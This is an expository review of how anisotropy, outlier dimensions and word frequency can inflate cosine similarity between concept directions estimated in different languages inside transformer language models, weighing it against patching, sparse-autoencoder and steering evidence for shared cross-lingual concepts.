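# Anisotropy, outlier dimensions and the cosine similarity of concept directions across languages

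## Concept directions, cosine similarity and anisotropy

A concept direction is a vector that researchers take to represent a concept, such as positive sentiment or negation, among the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. A researcher can estimate a direction for positive sentiment from English text and another from French text in the same model, then measure the angle between them. A small angle could mean that the model uses one concept of positive sentiment in both languages. Whether it supports that conclusion depends on how the model's numbers are distributed, and in most current models they are distributed very unevenly.

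### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an output and adds it to what came in:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ for everything that layer computes, including what it brings in from other tokens. After any layer, a token's vector is the sum of its original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the residual-stream vector at one token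 after one layer.

Some individual coordinates of this vector stand out in trained models, although in theory none should matter more than another. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* confirms that coordinates stand out and provisionally attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that normalizes its updates separately for each coordinate.

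### The difference of means

The usual recipe for a concept direction is a subtraction. The researcher collects *n* examples with the concept and *m* without it, records the activation for each at some chosen layer, and takes the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{+} \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j^{-}$$

For positive sentiment in English, the examples with the concept might be "wonderful", "kind" and "delicious", and those without it "awful", "nasty" and "disgusting". Both groups consist of English adjectives, so whatever the model computes about being English or being an adjective should largely cancel. What remains should be whatever separates the groups, which the researcher hopes is sentiment. The same procedure with "merveilleux", "gentil" and "délicieux" against "affreux", "méchant" and "dégoûtant" gives a French direction. With invented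 numbers, in a residual stream of only three coordinates, the result might look like this:

| | Average, positive words | Average, negative words | Concept direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (20, 4, 1) | (20, 0, −1) | (0, 4, 2) |
| French | (20, 1, 3) | (20, −1, −1) | (0, 2, 4) |

Published studies often use matched sentences in place of single words. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, used 100 pairs per language in English, Hausa and Yoruba, each pair a pleased and an annoyed message about the same topic. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, estimated negation directions in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese from 150 pairs per language that differ only in whether the verb is negated. With pairs, researchers average the differences, which gives the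 same vector as subtracting the averages. Researchers also have to choose a layer and a position in the sentence at which to read the activation. Said and colleagues mainly read the final token, and Nguyen and colleagues read either the verb or the final token.

A direction obtained this way is an estimate, and sometimes a poor one. Said and colleagues repeatedly split their topics in half, computed a sentiment direction from each half, and compared the two using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Across four models, the similarity ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 in English but only from 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. A simple classifier could still tell pleased from annoyed Yoruba messages better than chance. A low similarity between an English and a Yoruba direction may therefore be due to a noisy Yoruba estimate rather than a difference between the concepts.

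### Cosine similarity, and why 0.9 looks like a lot

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 + \dots + a_d b_d}{|a|\,|b|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so scaling them to length 1 first, as some researchers do, doesn't change the result. For the two invented directions above, the dot product is 4 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 16 and each vector has length √20, so the cosine similarity is 16/20, or 0.80.

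The numerator of cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, use these terms to calculate each coordinate's share of the total. A coordinate that is very large in both vectors can supply nearly all of it. In Google's Gemma-3-4B, Nguyen and colleagues found that a single coordinate raised the average similarity from 0.64 to 0.96.

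To judge whether 0.80 or 0.90 is high, one needs to know what unrelated directions would score. Suppose two directions are random and all *d* dimensions are in equal use. Rotate the space until the first direction lies along the first axis. The cosine is then just the first coordinate of the other direction, taken at length 1. The squares of that vector's *d* coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is favoured, so each square averages 1/*d*. The typical size of the cosine is therefore

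$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

For *d* = 4,096, a common size, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.9 is nearly 58 times as large and would essentially never occur by chance. The rule holds in real models for vectors that are random in this sense. When Nguyen and colleagues compared negation directions with random vectors, no cosine exceeded 0.06 in absolute value, while the negation directions of different languages had cosines between 0.48 and 0.82 with one another. The rule's weak point is its assumption that all dimensions are in equal use. If a handful of dimensions carry most of the variation, two unrelated directions have far fewer than 4,096 ways to differ, so their chance similarity is higher.

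### Anisotropy, outlier dimensions and massive activations

Activations are anisotropic, meaning that they spread unevenly across directions. If they spread evenly, the activations of two unrelated words would have a cosine near 0. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, sampled random words in three models and found average cosines well away from 0 in almost every layer. In the last layer of GPT-2, two random words had an average cosine of almost 1. Anisotropy is usually pictured as a narrow cone of vectors that start at the origin and point roughly the same way. Newer models are no less anisotropic. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, examined 21 models at the layers where languages appeared to share the most, and found mean cosines between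 random activations of 0.86 to 0.99.

Activations with the same mean random cosine can be distributed differently. They may be clustered far from the origin, which gives any two of them a high cosine similarity, or they may vary almost entirely along a few axes, or both. OPT-6.7B, an older and mostly English model, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B both have a mean random cosine of 0.99. Yet Holmström and colleagues needed 3,477 axes to capture 98% of the variance in OPT-6.7B, and only two in Qwen3-8B. The difference matters for concept directions because subtracting one average from another cancels an offset common to all activations but leaves the uneven variance in place.

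An outlier dimension, which Timkey and van Schijndel call a "rogue dimension", is a coordinate whose values or variance are far larger than those of the others. In the last layer of XLNet, another older model, they found one with an average value of 180, while the remaining coordinates averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) links very large coordinates to anisotropy. In models with huge values in their middle layers, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B with peaks around 8,000, one or two axes account for 50 to 90% of the variance at those depths, whereas in models whose values grow gradually it takes hundreds.

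The term "massive activation" is narrower, and "activation" here means a single number, not the whole vector. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, count a number as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer's output. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B they found such numbers in just two coordinates, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. At most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers that a layer produces for a short sentence are therefore massive. The largest was about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2, and it hardly changed from one input to the next.

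These values last because the residual stream is additive. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, one or two steps early in the network add the extreme values, later steps add comparatively little to those coordinates, and a few steps near the end cancel the values by adding ones of the opposite sign. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that 20 of 24 recent open models met the 2024 criterion. The largest values ranged from a little over 100 in some Qwen3.5 models to about 700,000 in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

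Anisotropy is a property of the whole set of activations, an outlier dimension is one coordinate that is large across many tokens, and a massive activation is one very large value at one token. Outlier dimensions and massive activations can occur in different coordinates. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B that were large across many tokens and layers, and none of them contained the massive activations.

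When estimating a concept direction, averaging over every token of a sentence includes the massive activations at the first token, whereas using only the activations at a mid-sentence verb or adjective mostly avoids them. An outlier dimension is present in both cases. The two terms are not always kept distinct in the literature. The Gemma coordinate that Nguyen and colleagues call a "massive-activation dimension" dominates directions they measured at ordinary words or sentence ends, so "outlier dimension" is probably the better term.

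### Activations and directions are different things to compare

In this literature, "cosine similarity" can mean the cosine between two activations, such as those of an English sentence and its French translation, or the cosine between two concept directions, each of which is a difference between average activations. The two are easy to confuse.

In the invented example, the average for positive English words, (20, 4, 1), and the average for negative French words, (20, −1, −1), have a cosine of 0.96, although the words are opposite in sentiment and belong to different languages. Nearly all of that similarity comes from the shared first coordinate, 20. This coordinate cancels out in the concept directions, so their cosine of 0.80 comes entirely from the other two coordinates. It cancels exactly only because the example holds it fixed, which a real model may not do.

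Most work on anisotropy measures activations, including that of Ethayarajh, Timkey and van Schijndel, and Holmström and colleagues. Much of the work on how languages relate inside a model does too. For example, *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) compares the activations of 2,000 translated sentences. It also compares each Finnish sentence with 50 random English ones as a null baseline. A null baseline is the similarity that remains after the researcher breaks the correspondence being tested, in this case between a sentence and its translation.

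The similarity of a model's activations does not by itself show how similar its concept directions are. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, studied models that produce both text and images. Text and image activations are clearly separated in these models, yet for many concepts the directions estimated from text and from images are similar. Activations can also be more similar than concept directions. Random activations in Qwen3-8B have a mean cosine of 0.99, while the negation directions of different languages in the smaller Qwen3-4B average 0.68. Showing that the similarity of a model's concept directions is inflated therefore requires measuring the directions themselves, because evidence that the activations are anisotropic is not enough.

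### Three readings of a high cosine

Suppose the English and French sentiment directions in some model have a cosine of 0.9. The most direct reading is that the model has one concept of positive sentiment for both languages. The 1/√*d* rule makes this persuasive, since a coincidence of that size looks impossible in thousands of dimensions. Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, reason similarly about negation, conditionality and politeness in seven languages, and label cosines of 0.80 or more "strong, consistent geometric structure". Their scale doesn't quite fit this case, because they work with models that output one vector per sentence and score how close a predicted sentence vector is to the actual one, rather than comparing directions.

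A more sceptical reader would treat the 0.9 as an artefact until shown otherwise. A few outlier dimensions might dominate both directions, or positive words might be more frequent than negative ones in both languages, so that the two directions reflect word frequency rather than sentiment. Timkey and van Schijndel argue that any similarity-based analysis of such models has to account for outlier dimensions, which they call "rogue dimensions", though they measured activations. Their remedy is standardization, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Whitening is a stronger remedy. It rescales along the axes of the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together, so that the variance is equal in every direction.

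Others regard the cosine as weak evidence, even when it isn't inflated, until an intervention supports it. The usual intervention is steering, in which the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and checks whether the output changes as predicted. If the English direction makes French text more positive and a random vector of the same length (the random-direction control) does not, then the direction has an effect in French that an arbitrary disturbance would not. Zeng and colleagues chose steering because they consider it "fundamentally causal" and similarity only correlational. On this view, a cosine of 0.9 may come from coordinates that don't affect sentiment in the output, and two directions with a cosine of 0.6 may still have the same effect.

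## The case that similar directions show a shared concept

French and English text describe much the same world. A model that learns from English text that rain makes streets wet can apply this in French only if it processes "rain" and "pluie" in partly the same way. Researchers who treat a high cosine as evidence of a shared concept therefore expect sharing before they measure anything, and they also have evidence for it that doesn't depend on cosines.

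### Why a model would reuse one representation

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* that learning a concept such as the plural once takes fewer parameters than learning it again for every language. Sharing concepts also reduces the number of directions a model needs. Suppose a model needs 1,000 concepts in 23 languages. It needs 23,000 directions if each language has its own direction for each concept, but only 1,023 if the languages share them (1,000 for the concepts and 23 to record which language is in use). A residual stream of 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, which is enough for the shared set but not the separate one. Models can fit in more directions by letting some overlap, but overlap causes interference.

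An argument in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) implies that shared concepts also reduce the number of procedures a model needs for translation. The model needs one procedure per output language for turning concepts into words, or 23 in this example, instead of one for every ordered pair of languages, which is 23 × 22 = 506.

The argument from economy doesn't predict complete sharing. Brinkmann and colleagues note that grammatical categories differ between languages. For example, Finnish has many more cases than German, and the same noun often has different genders in different languages. A shared representation could carry one language's associations into another, and preventing that takes extra parameters.

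Dumas and colleagues also write down what independent concepts and languages would look like geometrically. The activation for concept *C* in language *ℓ* would be a sum of two parts:

$$h_{C,\ell} = z_C + z_\ell$$

Applied to a difference of means, this gives the same direction in every language, because the language part cancels:

$$v_{\text{English}} = (z_{\text{pos}} + z_{\text{English}}) - (z_{\text{neg}} + z_{\text{English}}) = z_{\text{pos}} - z_{\text{neg}} = v_{\text{French}}$$

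If two languages fully shared a concept, the cosine between their directions for it would be 1, apart from sampling error. A lower value suggests partial sharing or a noisy estimate. How strongly a high cosine supports a shared concept depends on how well other causes of high cosines can be ruled out.

### Similarities across languages

Freenor and Alvarez used 1,000 sentence pairs for each change in meaning, such as negation, in each of seven languages (English, Spanish, Japanese, Tamil, Thai, Arabic and Zulu). They learned the average change in sentence vectors from one language, applied it to neutral sentences in all seven, and scored the predicted vectors against the real ones. Across all combinations of languages and three embedding models, the mean score was 0.788 for negation, 0.780 for conditionality and 0.762 for politeness. Scores for politeness also varied most, which fits the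 shared-concept reading, since conventions of politeness differ between cultures more than negation does.

A high score wasn't guaranteed, since a method that fits one global rotation reached only 0.25 to 0.62 across languages. But a sentence and its negation usually differ by a word or two, so their vectors are probably close before any change is applied, and 0.788 has to be judged against that starting point. The negation directions that Nguyen and colleagues took from the residual stream are closer to the case discussed here.

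*CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering the language in which a model answers, reports that its vectors for 32 languages cluster by language family. These vectors represent languages rather than concepts such as sentiment, but they are also differences of means, computed from 10 million tokens per language. Cosines are high within the Romance, Germanic and Slavic families. A shared alphabet can't fully explain this, because the Slavic group includes Russian and Ukrainian, written in Cyrillic, as well as Polish, Czech and Slovak, written in Latin letters. An artefact that raised every cosine equally would not produce these clusters, but it could still raise all the cosines on top of a real pattern.

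These vectors can also steer the language a model answers in. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering with them scored 84.5 out of 100 on a measure that combines answering in the right language with answering the question, while asking for the language in the prompt scored about 67. On the more multilingual Aya-Expanse-8B, steering did worse than instructions in English, scoring 83.1 against 90.2. Results on the Llama model ranged from 97.6 for Chinese to 8.5 for Tibetan. A difference of means can therefore capture something the model uses, at least in the case of languages.

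### Moving a concept from one prompt to another

Cosines don't show whether the model uses what is similar. Activation patching tests this more directly. The researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and observes how the output changes. Dumas and colleagues applied this to single-word translation in Llama 2 7B, and later work builds on their design. One prompt might ask for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the other for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon".

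The first experiment used 200 pairs of prompts and copied the activation at the last token from one prompt to the other, one layer at a time. Copying at layers 0 to 11 did not change the answer, the Chinese word for "lemon". At layers 12 to 16 the model tended to answer "limone", Italian for "lemon", and at later layers "libro", Italian for "book". The model evidently determined the output language before the concept, and each could change without the other.

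Next they copied the activation at the word to be translated, at a chosen layer and all later ones. The model now gave the Chinese word for "book". This doesn't rule out language-specific concepts, because the activation might encode the German word in particular and the model might have a German-to-Chinese procedure. So they averaged the activations for "book" over prompts in five input languages and inserted the average. The probability of the correct Chinese word went up, whereas if each activation were tied to its language, the average should have been a mixture that no procedure could translate well. Averaging over different prompts in a single pair of languages brought no such gain. Averaging across languages also helped in other models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

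In this experiment, the Chinese word itself may have contributed to the gain, because Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *When Meanings Meet* by leaving out both languages of the target prompt, and English as well. They also used a broader set of nouns, 398 in 256 pairs, and required the whole output word to be right, whereas Dumas and colleagues had measured the probability of its first token. They examined EuroLLM-1.7B at 26 points during its training.

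Even early in training, inserting the averaged concept produced the right word at least as often as asking the model to translate that word normally for most language pairs. Concepts taken from English-only prompts worked about equally well over the course of training, so there was little sign of a long first phase in which each language had its own concepts. The gains were largest when the output language was English, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian.

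Körner and colleagues also had native speakers review the outputs, which showed that some of the improvement from averaging does not come from better translation. This weakens part of the earlier argument. For example, the French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The model translated it as "avocado" without patching, but as "attorney", the expected answer, when given the averaged concept, because the words in the other languages share only that sense. Similarly, the model copied the French "tour" unchanged into English until patching turned it into "tower". These results still support shared concepts, because an average that selects the common sense must contain something the languages share, but the size of the gain is a poor measure of how good those concepts are.

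Patching also failed more often for rare words, and for some it almost never produced the right word. Word frequency affected ordinary translation much less. Evidence for a shared concept of "book" may therefore not extend to concepts that were rare in the model's training data.

### Grammatical features in 23 languages

Brinkmann and colleagues looked for shared grammatical concepts rather than shared nouns. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to break an activation down into a few features from a large set. Each feature has its own direction in the residual stream, so a feature that is active for plurals in English, French and Turkish is a single direction shared by all three languages.

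They studied the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English, and of Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages. For each language and grammatical concept, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that detects the concept from activations, and listed the 32 features that most influenced it. Different languages shared up to half of the features for a concept. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Different concepts shared on average 13.9% of their multilingual features. The two percentages are computed slightly differently, but the second gives a rough idea of how much overlap to expect without a shared concept.

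Then they removed features and retested the probes on Llama-3-8B. Removing all the multilingual features lowered average accuracy to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter lowered it to 64%. The second result is more informative, because a feature only had to be influential in two languages to count as multilingual.

Removing features from a probe's input shows what the probe relied on, but the model might rely on something else. A translation experiment partly addresses this. Changing a single feature was often enough to turn singular into plural or present into past in the model's translations, usually without disturbing other grammatical properties. For some concepts one feature wasn't enough, and the researchers had to choose feature values by hand, often outside the normal range. The autoencoders also learned their features from mostly English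 text, so they may have missed features specific to other languages, which would make sharing look more extensive than it is.

### Models that learned only one language

The argument from economy applies to a single model that must fit many languages into one residual stream. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether similar structure appears without that constraint. It uses Goldfish, a family of small models, each trained on text in one language, with its own vocabulary and parameters. For the nine languages in the main analysis, the non-English training text contained at most 0.1% English.

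Two such models have no common coordinate system, so direction 17 in the English model is unrelated to direction 17 in the German one, and a cosine between their activations is meaningless. Zhou and colleagues therefore began with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether sentences that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. Rotating either space doesn't change the result. Over 36 language pairs, CKA averaged 0.78 for translated sentences and 0.17 after they shuffled the pairing. They acknowledge that a few high-variance components can dominate CKA, but shuffling leaves those components in place, so their presence alone can't explain the gap. The gap could still partly reflect sentence length, because translations tend to be similar in length as well as meaning, and shuffling removes both similarities.

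Their next result is harder to explain by length. They fitted a rotation on about 4,000 translated sentences and used it to map sentence activations from one model to the other. For new sentences, the nearest activation in the second model belonged to the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. Researchers had known since the 2010s that a rotation roughly maps one language's word vectors onto another's, and this result extends that finding to the activations of whole sentences in transformers.

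Finally, they tested whether facts transfer between models. They took the activation for a country's name in the English model, rotated it, and inserted it into a second model that was completing a sentence about a different country's capital. This raised the probability of the inserted country's capital in 66 to 85% of cases, depending on the language. Inserting the second model's own activation for that country did so in 76 to 98% of cases. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the English activations did so in about 50% of cases, which is chance. This control helps rule out anisotropy as the explanation, because the random vectors are exactly as anisotropic as the real ones but carry no facts.

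The study's abstract reports that the prediction flips to the new capital in most cases, but the measure counts any rise in probability, however small. The researchers also chose the starting layer for each language partly by how well the rotation performed. An earlier abstract, *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?*, reported transfer with no learned mapping, but in the full study, unrotated activations did worse than chance.

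If separate models trained on different languages arrange concepts alike, it is more plausible that a single model trained on all of those languages arranges concepts alike in each of them. But this result also shows that two languages can have the same arrangement of concepts while their raw directions are unrelated. A cosine can detect the shared arrangement only if training on both languages at once gives them common coordinates.

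### Agreement in cosine predicts steering within one language

There is also evidence that cosines between activation differences are related to a model's behaviour. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed steering directions for 36 behaviours and personality traits in Llama 2 7B Chat, each from 250 pairs of English examples. Steering had larger effects and went wrong less often when the differences for individual pairs had high cosines with their average. In the related workshop paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering moved 29 to 43% of test examples the wrong way, depending on the phrasing of the training prompts.

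Vector length may explain part of the link between agreement and steering. If the individual differences all have length 1 and any two of them have cosine *c*, their average has a length of about √*c*, or about half the original length at *c* = 0.25. Behaviours with little agreement therefore produce shorter vectors, which have less effect when added. Length explains less well why steering also goes in the wrong direction more often for these behaviours, so agreement probably also indicates how well a single direction fits the concept.

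In another of Braun's results, seven ways of phrasing the training prompts gave clearly different directions for the same behaviour, yet these steered about equally well. A low cosine didn't mean a different effect, even within one language. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring that agreement between English and French examples marks a shared concept, even if agreement among English examples marks a coherent one.

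### What the view must still show

The experiments make it likely that models share concepts across languages for common nouns, grammatical categories and facts such as capitals, but they don't measure how much of a particular cosine is due to sharing. Dumas and colleagues and Körner and colleagues moved whole activations, which contain everything the model has computed about a word, and Brinkmann and colleagues worked with features from an autoencoder. A model could have a shared concept of positive sentiment even if a cosine of 0.9 between its English and French directions were mostly due to other causes.

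To rule that out, people who hold this view need to show that the similarity is specific to the concept. They can compare the English sentiment direction with French directions for tense, number or formality, estimated in the same way at the same layer and token position. A cosine similarity of 0.9 between the English and French sentiment directions is good evidence if the other comparisons give 0.1, but not if they give 0.85, because then almost any two directions in that model would look shared. Random vectors are too weak a comparison because they lack the uneven spread of real activations. A single alternative concept isn't enough either, since some concepts are related. Brinkmann and colleagues found that singular number and masculine gender had 40.6% of their features in common, which they attribute to languages that mark both on the same word.

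## The case that a few large dimensions and word frequency create the similarity

The sceptical explanation is that a high cosine comes from a few very large coordinates, which have the same sign in every language because of something unrelated to the concept, most plausibly word frequency. It is well documented that large coordinates dominate the cosines of activations, but the role of word frequency is still largely an inference.

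### What one large coordinate does to a cosine

Because the cosine is a sum over coordinates, one can read off what each coordinate *i* contributes:

$$\cos(a,b)=\sum_{i=1}^{d} c_i,\qquad c_i=\frac{a_i\,b_i}{|a|\,|b|}$$

Suppose the first coordinate accounts for a share *s* of each direction's squared length and has the same sign in both. Its size is then √*s* times the length of each direction, so it contributes √*s* × √*s* = *s*. The other coordinates form two shorter vectors, each √(1 − *s*) times as long as the full direction. If the cosine between these shorter vectors is *r*, they contribute (1 − *s*)*r*, and the total is

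$$\cos(a,b)=s+(1-s)\,r$$

If two directions each have 30 in one coordinate and a length of 10 in all the others together, their squared length is 900 + 100 = 1,000, so *s* = 0.9. The cosine is then 0.90 if the other coordinates are unrelated (*r* = 0), 0.95 if they are moderately similar (*r* = 0.5), and still 0.80 if they point in exactly opposite directions (*r* = −1). The other coordinates can therefore change the cosine only within the range from 0.80 to 1, and few researchers would draw different conclusions from 0.90 and 0.95.

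In a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, a coordinate needs to be about 190 times the typical size of the others to hold 90% of the squared length. Something close to this happens in Gemma-3-4B, where one coordinate raised the average cosine between negation directions from 0.64 to 0.96. If *s* is that coordinate's share of the squared length, solving 0.96 = *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.64 gives *s* ≈ 0.89, which is a rough estimate because both cosines are averages over pairs of languages. Without the coordinate, the average cosine of 0.64 was still far above what random vectors gave, so in this model the coordinate inflated a similarity that was already there.

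The formula assumes that the large coordinate has the same sign in both directions. If the signs differ, the cosine is −*s* + (1 − *s*)*r*, which is −0.90 for unrelated directions in the example. A large coordinate can therefore push the cosine toward −1 as well as +1. In a difference of means, the coordinate's sign depends on which group of examples has the higher average in it. To get +0.9 between English and French, the same group has to have the higher average in both languages, and anyone who calls the similarity an artefact has to explain why that would happen.

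### How far large coordinates dominate real activations

Timkey and van Schijndel applied this decomposition to GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four transformers with 12 layers and 768 dimensions each, and, for comparison, to Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word a single vector regardless of context. They ran the models on 85,000 tokens of English Wikipedia, sampled 500,000 random pairs of tokens, and averaged each coordinate's contribution over the pairs. For each transformer, the table gives the layer in which random tokens were most similar.

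| Model and layer | Mean cosine of random tokens | Share from the largest coordinate | Share from the largest three | *r*² after removing those three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 0.763 | 0.972 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 0.884 | 0.889 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 0.663 | 0.945 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.150 |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 0.031 | 0.077 | 0.993 |
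| GloVe | 0.104 | 0.105 | 0.296 | 0.954 |

Timkey and van Schijndel found that at most three of the 768 coordinates accounted for nearly all of the average cosine similarity in each of the four transformers they tested. They conclude that anisotropy in these models comes from a few coordinates rather than the whole space.

The last column shows how much of the variation in the original cosines is explained (*r*²) by cosines recomputed without the dominant coordinates. If a dominant coordinate had the same large value at every token, it would raise all cosines about equally. The rest of the vector would still determine which pairs looked more similar, so *r*² would stay high. In the late layers of the transformers, it was often very low. Removing a single coordinate from the last layer of XLNet lowered *r*² to 0.028, so almost entirely different pairs of tokens now counted as similar. In the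 initial embedding layers, before any context is added, removing the top coordinates usually changed little.

This second result is more worrying for concept directions, because a coordinate that varies widely between tokens can easily have different averages in the two groups, and subtracting those averages then does not cancel it.

Later work has confirmed the effect and shown that it isn't universal. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) measured the share of total variance in the largest coordinate for 19 models that turn a text into a single vector. The share was 41% in GPT-2, where random pairs of sentences had a mean cosine of 0.996. The larger this share, the more other similarity measures tended to outperform cosine at matching human labels (rank correlation 0.86). The largest gains came from measures that keep a single coordinate from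 dominating, such as comparing the rank order of the coordinates.

Parupudi also removed the ten directions of greatest variance. In the nine models with concentrated variance, this raised the correlation between cosine and the human labels from 0.32 to 0.42, while removing ten random directions made little difference. In the other ten models, removing the top directions lowered the correlation slightly. Those ten included most of the models trained specifically to compare texts, but also multilingual BERT, which had no such training. So one can't assume that a multilingual model has the problem without measuring it. The texts were mostly English, and Parupudi did not compare languages.

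### Do the dominant coordinates matter to the model?

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the coordinates that dominate the cosine also have a large influence on the model's predictions. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how much the predictions changed over 10,000 tokens. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the dominant coordinates had almost no influence, so a high cosine there need not reflect anything that strongly affects the predictions. The mismatch between a coordinate's contribution to the cosine and its influence on the predictions was milder in BERT. The dominant coordinates responded to full stops and to the first position in the text. In most layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of tokens in first position had a mean cosine above 0.99, compared with about 0.6 for tokens elsewhere.

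Other results from the same period seem to contradict this. According to *BERT Busters* (2021), disabling a handful of outlier dimensions severely disrupts six models of the BERT family. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues replicated this in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022). They disabled two outlier dimensions throughout BERT, which amounts to 48 parameters out of 110 million. The model's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 84.5% to 58.4%. Disabling two random dimensions had no effect.

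Much of the disagreement comes from method. Puccetti and colleagues disabled a dimension in every layer at once and counted it as an outlier only if this did much more damage than disabling other dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel chose dimensions by their contribution to the cosine and removed them from one layer. The models also differ. *BERT Busters* reports that the effect of disabling outliers varies in GPT-2 and XLNet, the two models in which Timkey and van Schijndel found the clearest mismatch.

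*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) examined the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and found that each had 4 to 38 dimensions with extreme values for at least half of all inputs. Setting these dimensions to zero lowered the accuracy of next-token prediction from 49.9% to 32.2% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 49.2% to 41.8% in Llama 3 8B. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%.

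Macocco and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping only the outlier dimensions. With just 36 of its 5,120 dimensions, Pythia-12B still predicted the next token correctly 4.7% of the time, mainly by predicting very common words. It predicted "the" for about 15,000 of 50,000 texts. So in most of the models, these dimensions raise the probability of frequent words, a sensible default when a few words make up so much of any text.

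The 2021 mismatch is therefore not a general rule, since the outlier dimensions of most modern models clearly affect their predictions. However, this gives little support to the shared-concept interpretation. If two directions are similar because both have a large component in a dimension that promotes common words, the similarity is real and the model uses it, but it reflects word frequency rather than sentiment. The finding applies to the last layer, and most of the outlier dimensions there are not outliers in earlier layers, where researchers often estimate concept directions.

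### Word frequency as a cause of outlier dimensions

Puccetti and colleagues had already linked outlier dimensions to how common the input token was in the training data. They ran BERT on encyclopedia text and, at each layer, correlated each token's frequency with the size of its value in the two outlier dimensions. Both correlations were much higher than for random dimensions. For one dimension, the correlation was strongest in layers 4 to 6, where disabling the dimension also did the most harm. For the other, it was strong near the input and faded towards the output. The overall pattern held when they left out the extremely frequent markers that BERT adds at the start and end of a text, and RoBERTa behaved similarly.

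To test whether frequency causes the outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller versions of BERT from the same starting point on differently prepared text. The first model's training text was ordinary, with a marker after every sentence. The second model's text had roughly a tenth as many markers. For the third, they randomly replaced many frequent tokens with rare ones, which flattened the frequency distribution. Disabling the worst outlier lowered accuracy from 79.6% to 66.9% in the first model and from 79.2% to 47.4% in the second, but only from 76.8% to 74.4% in the third.

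The experiment supports a causal role for frequency but does not settle the question. Replacing words at random also destroys grammar and meaning, and the third model was worse to begin with. Puccetti and colleagues note that this may partly explain its weaker outliers. They also measured how much damage disabling the outliers did, but did not measure the outliers' size or their effect on cosines.

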